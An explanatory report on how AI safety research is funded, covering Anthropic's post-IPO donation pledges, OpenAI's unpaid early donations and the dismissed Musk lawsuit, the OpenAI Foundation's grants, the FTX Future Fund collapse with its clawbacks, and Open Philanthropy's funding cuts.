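| Date | Share price | Founders' 80% | Fund, employee pledges and match |
|---|---|---|---|
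| Last private price | about $59 | $79 billion | $96 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $112 billion | $136 billion |
| Early trading, 19 November | about $95 | $128 billion | $156 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $118 billion | $144 billion |
| Low, later that week | $73.85 | $100 billion | $121 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $144 billion | $175 billion |
| Close, 3 December | about $121 | $164 billion | $199 billion |
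| 9:47 a.m., 4 December | $114.44 | $155 billion | $188 billion |

The close on 3 December was about 46% above the offer price. Seventeen minutes after the New York market opened the next morning, the price had dropped from its $124.17 peak to $114.44, 每日经济新闻 reported. That drop cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion, roughly seven times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in all of 2026.

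Such swings matter less to charities than they seem to, because most of the shares can't be sold yet and the money a charity gets depends on the price when it or the donor sells. A research group that raised its hiring plans on 3 December because the pledges had grown would have been relying on a price at which hardly any donors could sell.

The totals are also calculated as if the share price would hold while charities sold everything. The founders' pledge, the fund, the employee pledges and the match come to about 3 billion shares. Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record, sold 980 million. If charities and the fund tried to sell three times that many within a year or two, they would probably push the price down and receive much less than the table shows.

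Selling the shares evenly over ten years would put about 300 million on the market each year, which investors could absorb more easily. Some delay is therefore sensible even for a donor who wants to give quickly, and slow payment in the first few years won't prove the sceptics right. The sceptics would have stronger evidence if the founders had still not transferred many shares to charities by, say, 2030, because those transfers don't require anyone to sell at once.

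### How much is meant for AI safety

None of these commitments reserves any money for AI safety, and most of the purposes announced so far lie elsewhere.

The Public Benefit Fund looks the least likely to support independent safety research. Anthropic says its work on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) has commercial as well as public value, so it keeps that work inside the company. Its main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has also mentioned large donations to nonprofits, which could include outside safety groups, but it has not named AI safety as a priority for those donations.

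The company's other announced gifts follow a similar pattern. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for Claude Corps and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claude Corps is a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Fortune reports that Anthropic will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, along with free use of its Claude model. With 400 hosts, the cash grants would total only $4 million.

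The Bay Area money goes into a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for use through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the anti-poverty charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic told TechCrunch that this gift did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. The three commitments total $400 million, and none is for research into keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic pays for some outside safety research in other ways, for example by backing the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund.

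Anthropic's political spending is closer to the aims of AI safety. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is as much as Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to give that year. But this money pays for advocacy, so a laboratory can't use it to hire researchers. Anthropic treats it separately from its charitable giving and has promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. A safety group that lobbies for new laws would therefore need other funding for that work.

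The founders have said little about which causes they will choose. Amodei set out the 80% pledge in his January essay as a response to inequality, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A donor with that worry might reasonably give most of the money to poor people. Pollard reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. All seven founders work at a company that presents safety as its purpose, so some of their money will very likely go to AI safety, but we can't yet reliably estimate how much.

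Employees are the most promising source because so many have ties to effective altruism. But effective altruists also care about global health and animal welfare, and Pollard reports that charities in both areas are already seeking this money.

Even a small share of employee giving would matter to AI safety. At $83 a share, the employee pledges and match are worth about $66 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety through donor-advised funds, the funds would hold $6.6 billion. At the 20% annual payout that Berger cites as typical, safety groups would receive about $1.3 billion in the first full year. That is 70% of what Manifund expects from the main funders in 2026. At a 5% payout, safety groups would receive $330 million.

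The one-tenth share is only an illustration. If employees gave 2% to AI safety, the 20% payout would provide about $270 million in the first year. A 5% payout would provide $66 million, slightly less than Epoch AI's latest three-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

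## OpenAI as a lab founded on promised donations

OpenAI's first donors gave far less than they promised, whereas it is too early to tell how well Anthropic's founders and staff will keep their promises. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with $1 billion in announced commitments. It received about an eighth of that in donations, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors.

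### A number chosen to impress

OpenAI named nine backers in its launch announcement, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business. It said they had together committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It didn't say how much each backer would give or when.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes the $1 billion as Musk's own commitment. The announcement didn't say that, but the description has some basis in a November 2015 email from Musk to his co-founders, which OpenAI published in 2024. Musk wrote that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the others didn't provide.

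A charity might try to enforce such an offer through promissory estoppel, by showing that it hired people because of the promise. But the email set no payment dates, and OpenAI is not known to have tried to collect the rest.

### How much arrived

Musk testified in April 2026, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," after OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had asked him several times. He gave the money between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

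Some sources put Musk's donations above $38 million. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, but nothing he said in court supports that figure. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts his gifts at about $44 million. The extra $6 million may include the rent he paid on an office building for OpenAI, but the reports don't break the totals down. Musk testified that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas.

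OpenAI said in a published description of its structure that the nonprofit received about $130.5 million in total donations. If Musk gave $38 million of that, everyone else gave about $92 million.

Much of that money seems to have come late. In November 2017 Brockman took notes on a conversation in which Musk complained that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". If his $38 million was 70%, the lab had received about $54 million after two years, with about $16 million from other donors. The notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), also show Musk saying there were "all these names on the website and they haven't contributed". He may have been exaggerating, since he was explaining why he thought the lab could never raise enough.

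He did mention that "dustin" had donated, presumably meaning Dustin Moskovitz. Earlier that year Coefficient Giving had granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, had joined OpenAI's board.

Musk testified that he stopped giving to OpenAI because he had lost confidence in the people running it. He was not short of money and was still interested in AI. Figures on how often donors keep their pledges can't be used to distinguish donors who stop for this reason from those who simply don't follow through, but a small research group with one main donor risks losing its funding this way whenever the two disagree.

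### From donations to a company

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders, including Musk, were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. According to notes of a call that September, Musk wanted to work out how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a company, but said he "would not shut down the non-profit".

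The talks failed over who would control the company. Musk wanted an initial majority of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk testified that new investors would soon have diluted his majority. OpenAI says he gave no assurance of that and told the others he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

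Musk then made an offer through Shivon Zilis, his liaison to the lab. Brockman and Sutskever would commit to the nonprofit, give Musk two more board seats, promise not to leave for a time and agree not to recruit one another's staff. OpenAI says he might "resume funding" if they accepted. Musk was by then using the unpaid part of the pledge to bargain, which he could not have done if he had transferred the whole sum in 2015.

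They did not accept. In notes from 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that the lab needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money right then wouldn't make the work go faster. In the long run, he wrote, it would need about $10 billion. Musk thought donors who saw that number would "run to the hills".

In January 2018 Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraising round and backed a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency. By the end of the month he no longer supported the plan and thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, about a hundred times what the nonprofit had received from all its donors.

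### Would the full billion have been enough?

Brockman's notes give some support to the idea that OpenAI became a business because its donors didn't pay. He listed three acceptable ways forward, and the second was a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding". According to the same notes, Sutskever had said that he could also be happy with the nonprofit.

But the full $1 billion wouldn't have lasted long. If the lab had spent $150 million in 2018 and its costs had doubled each year, it would have spent $1.05 billion by the end of 2020, about three years after Brockman wrote his notes. If the donors had instead put the $1 billion in an endowment that paid out 5% a year, the lab would have had $50 million a year, a third of what Brockman thought it might need for 2018 alone.

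Donations also couldn't solve the recruitment problem. A nonprofit can pay high salaries if its donors are generous enough, but it has no shares to offer, and OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that offered them.

Even so, those three years would have let the founders negotiate with investors later, with better results to show and less fear of running out of money. Musk would also have had less leverage over them in the autumn of 2017. The missing money probably affected when OpenAI turned to investors and on what terms, but the cost of computing made it likely that OpenAI would turn to them eventually.

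OpenAI's stronger claim, that donations could never have met the cost, is true of the donors it had but not quite true of those it might have had. Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, promising to give away at least half his fortune. Forbes valued that fortune at about $20 billion in early 2018, so half was about $10 billion. But Brockman wrote in his notes of a talk with Zilis, "of course E isn't going to put personal money on the line".

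OpenAI published Brockman's notes to defend itself, and it chose which pages to show. They are still better evidence than most of what the two sides have said since, because Brockman wrote them for himself years before the lawsuit, and some of them embarrass him. The founders also stood to gain personally from a company. Musk testified that they really wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". That may be partly right, but Musk had asked for a majority of the shares himself.

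### What Musk said his gifts had bound OpenAI to

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, mainly for breach of charitable trust. When someone gives property to a charity for a specific purpose, the law can treat the charity as holding it in trust, which means the charity must use it only for that purpose. Musk argued that he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and openly for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that made insiders rich. His second claim, for unjust enrichment, covered what they had gained, and in a third he accused Microsoft of helping.

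Musk told the jury that he objected to starting as a charity and then converting to a for-profit company, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". He said he had no objection to for-profit AI companies as such and was running one himself. His lawyer, Steven Molo, said that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into its for-profit subsidiary and left the nonprofit as a "shell".

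Musk asked the court to make the defendants pay OpenAI's nonprofit as much as $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government, or $150 billion, according to Michigan Public. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

OpenAI answered that there was no trust to breach. Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, told the jury that Musk's money had come without conditions. Ortutay reports that the company also denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever. The notes of the September 2017 call helped OpenAI because they showed Musk planning a for-profit company himself, so he couldn't easily say that his gifts had ruled one out.

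The notes also helped Musk. Brockman had written that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". This suggests that Brockman felt he owed Musk something, but it doesn't show that Musk attached a legal condition to his gifts between 2015 and 2017. A signed gift agreement stating their purpose would have helped Musk far more than Brockman's notes did.

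### A verdict about the calendar

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

For the main claim, Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. The news site devtake gives the cutoff dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. Musk testified that he lost confidence in stages and concluded only in late 2022 that Altman was trying to "steal the charity", which would have put him just inside every deadline. The jurors didn't accept this. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019.

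The jurors never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it, because they didn't get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk's own misconduct, trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, meant he didn't deserve a remedy, but the jurors didn't need to consider this (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

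Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder (2026), and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the verdict would set a precedent "to loot charities", as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. It doesn't set that precedent, because a trial verdict doesn't bind other courts and this one dealt only with dates. Musk will find the verdict hard to overturn, because the date by which someone should have known something is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to second-guess juries and trial judges on facts. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

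### Who can hold a recipient to its purpose

Musk got nothing from the courts, even though he had more advantages than almost any other donor will have. He co-founded the charity, sat on its board, gave more than anyone else in its first two years and could afford any lawyer.

Time limits on lawsuits are especially hard on donors because charities usually change gradually. OpenAI discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, created one in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. Suing at the first step may look paranoid, so a donor may wait for proof and miss the deadline.

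State attorneys general, who supervise charities, achieved more than Musk did, although they had given OpenAI nothing. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk had asked the judge to block its restructuring because the attorneys general of California and Delaware might never approve it. The judge refused. The two attorneys general then negotiated with OpenAI, and in October 2025 they allowed a revised plan with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

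Those protections are stronger than any Musk obtained with $38 million, but they depend on officials who have many other charities to watch and may be less interested in AI after the next election.

A donor who wants firmer assurance can write the purpose into the gift agreement, require regular reports and keep a right to the money if the charity abandons the purpose. The women's group that paid for a Vanderbilt dormitory in 1933 could still enforce its condition some seventy years later. But a condition that strict can remain binding after the reasons for it no longer hold. Musk's lawyer accused OpenAI of abandoning open source, meaning the free publication of its software. In 2015, many people thought this was a good way to stop one company from controlling AI. Many safety researchers now think that publishing the most capable models would be reckless, because anyone could remove their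 safeguards. If Musk had made openness a legal condition of his gifts, he might have forced the lab to do something dangerous.

### The foundation's $25 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit received little from its donors but is now among the richest charities in the world. In the October 2025 restructuring it took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. (The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* mistakenly gives that sum as the value of the whole company.) EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

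At the time of the restructuring, the foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience" but, as Newsday points out, gave no time frame. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the foundation's resilience programme, was no firmer later, writing in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation expects to spend the $25 billion "in the years ahead".

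The foundation has set one nearer target. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. Only part of that counts towards the $25 billion commitment, because it also covers jobs and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, that commitment would take more than 25 years to fulfil. If the foundation instead spent 5% of its $167 billion each year, as a private foundation would have to, it could finish in three years. The 5% rule probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit has previously filed its tax returns as a public charity.

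The foundation has not set aside a share for AI safety in the sense of keeping advanced models under control. In March, Taylor listed three concerns under AI resilience: children, biological threats and model safety. By June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity. He wrote that the early OpenAI team had thought the outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making a model's aims match what people intend. He still calls that work critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". If the foundation split $12.5 billion equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $3.1 billion over an unknown number of years.

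The plans for model safety include work that independent groups want to do. Taylor mentions "independent testing and evaluations", and Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models. The OpenAI Foundation says it added Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit that studies alignment, so at least one director knows the field well.

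### What the foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 American community groups that December. Another $9.5 million followed in a second round. In October 2026 the foundation announced $50 million more for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

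The OpenAI Foundation's giving sped up sharply in 2026. In April it announced its first $100 million of grants for life sciences. In June Zaremba reported that it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost.

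| | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |
| Grants approved, April to early December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Paid by late September 2026 | nearly $200 million | 0.1% |
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |

The foundation reached its target of $1 billion in approvals about four months early. Few of the billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge moved that fast in their first year. But $1 billion is a very small share of the foundation's assets, and safety researchers can't tell how much of it is for them until the foundation publishes its AI grants.

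This commitment is safer than a founder's pledge in that the shares already belong to a charity, so nobody can decide to keep them for their children. But research groups have no legal claim to any of the $25 billion, and the charity's board can change its priorities at any time. The people setting those priorities are also close to the company. Bret Taylor chairs both the charity's board and the company's, and the head of the resilience programme spent more than a decade at OpenAI.

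### Who pays for a delay

A lab's funding sources partly determine whether it can afford to delay a new model if its leaders think the model needs six more months of safety work.

A lab funded by donations may have to race for its next gift much as a company races for customers. People who fund a lab, as opposed to a policy group, usually want it to be near the front, because a lab that falls behind has less influence on how others build AI. At OpenAI, Brockman expected to raise money more easily after two impressive demonstrations, one with a robot hand and one with a team of AI players in a video game. Musk gave up on the lab when he thought it was losing to Google. If one donor supplies 70% of the cash, that donor's impatience is enough to create this pressure. Such a lab loses no sales by waiting, though, and donors who gave because they were worried about AI may even approve.

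A charity that owns part of an AI lab can lose money when the lab delays a model. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $17 billion on paper, which is 17 times what it approved in its first eight months of serious grantmaking. When OpenAI restructured, it also gave the foundation a warrant for extra shares that pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which adds to the incentive to avoid delays. A board that wants to cure diseases could also honestly believe that releasing a model sooner would save more lives.

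The foundation has enough money to be cautious, though. If its $167 billion fell by 80%, it would still have $33 billion, enough to meet its whole $25 billion commitment. It is spending so little of its wealth that even then it wouldn't have to cancel any grant it has approved so far. The stronger pressure against caution comes from the investors and employees who own the other three-quarters of the company and have no charitable mission to weigh against their losses.

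The nonprofit's board faced that pressure in November 2023, when it used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him to delay a model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if it ordered a long delay, but it would face the same employees and investors. The 2025 conditions give its safety committee a clearer right to stop a release, but they cannot prevent staff from leaving.

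EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. These results give OpenAI more reason to release its next model on time, and a delay would make its largest charitable shareholder poorer.

There is also a case for a safety funder to own AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the risks grow, but so does the value of the shares that pay for work on them. If progress stalls, the funder has less money but also less need for it. This works better with shares in many AI companies than in one, because a scandal or accident at OpenAI could make safety research more urgent while wiping out much of the foundation's wealth. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has the same weakness because it holds only Anthropic shares.

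The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling some of its shares. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from special voting rights and doesn't depend on keeping a quarter of the shares. Bloomberg Government described OpenAI in April as poised to list its shares, which would make them easier to sell. If the foundation then gradually sold $25 billion of shares and put the proceeds into ordinary investments, its promised grants would no longer depend on how soon OpenAI released its next model. At the year-end valuation, it would still own about $115 billion of the company.

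## What happens when a few donors hold most of the money

AI safety has already lost one of its largest funders within days. The FTX Future Fund, which got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, lasted less than nine months. When it collapsed in November 2022, some groups lost money it had promised them and others had to return money they had already received. The remaining funders became more selective, which affected even groups that had never applied to the Future Fund.

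### What the Future Fund promised

When it launched in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give away $1 billion. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through work on AI and pandemics, and to learn how to give away large sums quickly. It gave more than 100 people (regrantors) budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award as they saw fit, and it typically approved their choices within 72 hours.

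By the middle of the year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors had picked 60 of the 76, at an average of about $180,000 each, so many of the recipients were probably individuals or small teams with little in reserve.

Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Some of those awards were still unpaid on 10 November, when the fund's staff resigned. In an open letter, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

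The fund never published a total for the unpaid grants. If AI still made up 15% of its awards in September, the fund had awarded about $24 million for AI, and some fraction of that went unpaid. This is small compared with what the field receives now, but a researcher who had left a job to take up a grant could lose a year's income.

Other Bankman-Fried charities stopped paying too. One of them, Building a Stronger Future, had awarded a grant to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and Fortune reported that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica's managers told staff they would find the money elsewhere, which an established newsroom can do more easily than a new research group. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, described academics at top universities who never got their promised funds and others who were trying to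 repay grants before anyone could order them to.

### Who stepped in

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the obvious replacement for the Future Fund. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community, but did not promise to take over their grants. Grantees could apply if they had not received all their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors.

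It later reported spending $753,162 on career transitions for individual grantees. It listed its grants to affected organisations separately, so the total it replaced was larger, though how much larger is hard to work out.

Commenters on Open Philanthropy's announcement disagreed about how much of the Future Fund's lost funding it should replace. One argued that it should spend considerably more for a year or so, because the people and project ideas were all still there and each dollar would achieve more than when money was plentiful. Another replied that the Future Fund's approval didn't prove a project was any good, and suggested three-month exit grants for the weaker ones. Both arguments have some force, since the fund had moved fast on purpose and had expected some of its grants to fail. But a grantee could not know in advance whether its project would be counted among the weaker ones.

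### How a bankrupt donor's estate recovers gifts

When an American company goes bankrupt, the people who manage its estate try to collect as much as they can for its creditors. They can demand the return of some gifts the company made. Charities feared these demands, known as clawbacks, after FTX failed.

The estate must first show that the company made the gift recently enough. Federal bankruptcy law covers gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws, which an estate can also use, usually cover four. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so all its grants fell within both periods.

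Next, the estate must show either that the donor made the gift in order to cheat its creditors, or that the donor was insolvent (roughly, it owed more than it owned) and received less than fair value in return. The second test doesn't require dishonesty. Almost any gift by an insolvent donor meets it, because donors don't usually get anything of equal value for a gift.

A recipient has a defence if it acted in good faith and gave something of value for the money. This protects a landlord who collected rent from a company without knowing it was a fraud, but it seldom protects a charity, because even an innocent charity gave the donor nothing in return. Federal law exempts some gifts from the insolvency test, broadly those worth up to 15% of an individual donor's gross income for the year. The exemption doesn't cover gifts by companies, or gifts that a donor made to cheat creditors.

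Suppose a crypto company gives a research group $1 million in March and goes bankrupt in November, after the group has spent $600,000 on salaries. The estate can demand the full $1 million, even though the group has only $400,000 left. The researchers can keep their pay because they worked for it. But if the group had granted $100,000 to another charity, the estate might also try to recover that money from the charity.

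The estate also has a deadline to sue, generally two years after the bankruptcy begins. For FTX this was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. To preserve a claim past that date, the estate needed to have filed a lawsuit or obtained a signed agreement extending the deadline, and a letter demanding money was not enough. Recipients abroad could face longer limits under local law. One in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to expire, though he doubted that the estate's American lawyers would pursue such a small grant.

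### What charities gave back

The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that served as the legal home of several effective altruist organisations. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the two paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $22.5 million of that came from the American charity, according to Habryka, who runs the company behind the forum LessWrong. The two charities kept the gifts from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total. Most of that money was probably given too long ago for the estate to reclaim.

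Effective Ventures said that all the money it paid came either from FTX originally or from a donor who supported using it for the settlement. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the largest remaining funder covered part of the cost of FTX's failure.

Effective Ventures then decided to break up. Its projects, including Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, would become independent. Sharing one legal entity had let new projects start quickly, but it also exposed them all to the same debts.

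The FTX estate also tried to recover money that had passed through an intermediary. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through New Venture Fund and had sent it on to health charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and New Venture Fund each repay half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, and the estate agreed not to pursue the health charities.

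BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, had spent nearly all of its grant by the time FTX collapsed. Lightcone offered the FTX estate about $700,000, a large part of its remaining assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer and filed a complaint in court.

Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most customers would probably receive 118% of their claims, which was more than expected. The estate valued those claims at the low crypto prices of November 2022. Some investors had bought claims from customers for a few cents on the dollar soon after the collapse, and by May 2024 bids had reached 101 cents. Some of the money that charities returned may therefore have gone to hedge funds.

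For two years, even recipients who never heard from the estate risked having to return their grants. One waited until the deadline had passed and then gave the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly. A small research group could not easily wait like that, because it would have to leave a year's budget unspent.

### Why Anthropic shares are safer to accept

The FTX companies gave away money that they owed to their customers. A charity that sells donated Anthropic shares gets its cash from the investors who buy them. Transformer reported Kaufman's view that such gifts would be safe in a crash, and the legal tests support this view because they depend on the donor's finances at the time of the gift.

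Suppose an engineer with $10 million in shares and no debts gives half of them to a research group, which sells them immediately. A month later the price falls by 90%. She is much poorer, but the group keeps its $5 million because she was solvent when she gave and wasn't hiding anything from creditors. If the group had kept the shares, it would have only $500,000, because of the fall in price rather than a court order.

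Donors with large debts are an exception. If the same engineer had borrowed $6 million against her shares, after giving away $5 million she would own $5 million and owe $6 million. If she went bankrupt within two years, her creditors could try to recover much of the gift, though the 15% shield might protect a small part of it.

### When Meta's shares fell

The field's other big donors became much poorer in 2022, the year FTX failed. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook (now Meta), and technology shares fell sharply that year. In July, Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had dropped by about 40% since the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy cut its planned allocation to GiveWell for the year from $500 million to $350 million, which was still $50 million more than in 2021.

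Open Philanthropy's explanation of this cut shows that when a funder's assets shrink, the grantees it judges least cost-effective lose funding first. Open Philanthropy tries to rank possible grants by how much good each dollar does and to fund everything above a cut-off, which it calls the bar. When it has less money, it has to raise the bar. It expresses the bar as a multiple, where 1,000x means that a dollar does 1,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

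| | First $10 million | Next $10 million | Funded at a bar of 950x | Funded at a bar of 1,050x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 1,100x | 1,000x | $20 million | $10 million |
| Research on new malaria treatments | 2,000x | 500x | $10 million | $10 million |

With Berger and Favaloro's hypothetical multiples, a slightly higher funding bar halves the money for nets but doesn't affect money for the research. A charity can distribute many more nets at nearly the same cost per net, so much of its spending is just above the bar. Research is harder to expand because there are few suitable scientists to hire, and most research grants are either well above the bar or well below it.

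AI safety research in 2022 was probably more like the malaria research, which would have given it some protection from cuts. It may have less protection now, because many groups want larger computing budgets, and they can buy computing time much as a health charity buys nets. If the tenth million dollars of computing is nearly as useful as the first, a funder whose assets have shrunk can cut that spending with little regret.

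Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up about 60% from about $400 million in 2021, even though its available assets lost almost half their value over the year. It had aimed to give about double the 2021 figure, so it missed its target by perhaps $150 million. It also dropped its goal of tripling its giving by 2025.

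Open Philanthropy could do this because it had been spending slowly relative to its wealth. Berger and Favaloro thought it should ideally spend 8–10% of its remaining assets a year. A foundation with $10 billion that gives $400 million a year is spending 4%. If its assets halve, it can raise its giving to $450 million and still be at 9%. A foundation already giving 9%, or $900 million, would have to halve its giving to stay at that rate.

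Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was by then giving at close to its spend-down rate. Another crash as large as the one in 2022 could therefore hurt grantees more than that one did, unless their fortune has grown faster than the foundation's giving.

### How the bar rose for everyone

Individual grantees' funding can change a lot even when total funding is steady. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism. It had no money in FTX, but its own assets had fallen and it expected many more applications from groups that had lost FTX funding. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants.

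The pause ended within about two months. To set a new bar, staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some by funders linked to FTX. They then calculated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital annually for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years.

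*We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* reports that only 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over those 18 months would clearly have met the new bar. Another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little staff time to assess. Open Philanthropy's best single estimate was that 55% of the money would have qualified. It still expected its total giving in these areas to stay level or rise, because it now had more good applicants to choose from.

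A group could therefore lose its grant because another funder had failed, even if its work hadn't changed and its own funder was giving as much as before.

### GiveWell's experience with a large funder

GiveWell isn't an AI safety group, but it has published unusually detailed accounts of relying on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to GiveWell's recommended grants in 2020, $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* then announced a return to $100 million a year, a fall of more than 70%, although Open Philanthropy expected its overall giving to rise.

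GiveWell had some warning that Open Philanthropy might cut its funding. GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (2023) shows that it had been preparing for a middle case of $250 million in 2023, $100 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. It put the chance of getting as little as $5 million in each of 2024 and 2025 at about 25%, and had been holding back some spending in case of a cut. GiveWell received much less than it had first expected, but the funding was more certain because Open Philanthropy committed the money for all the years in advance.

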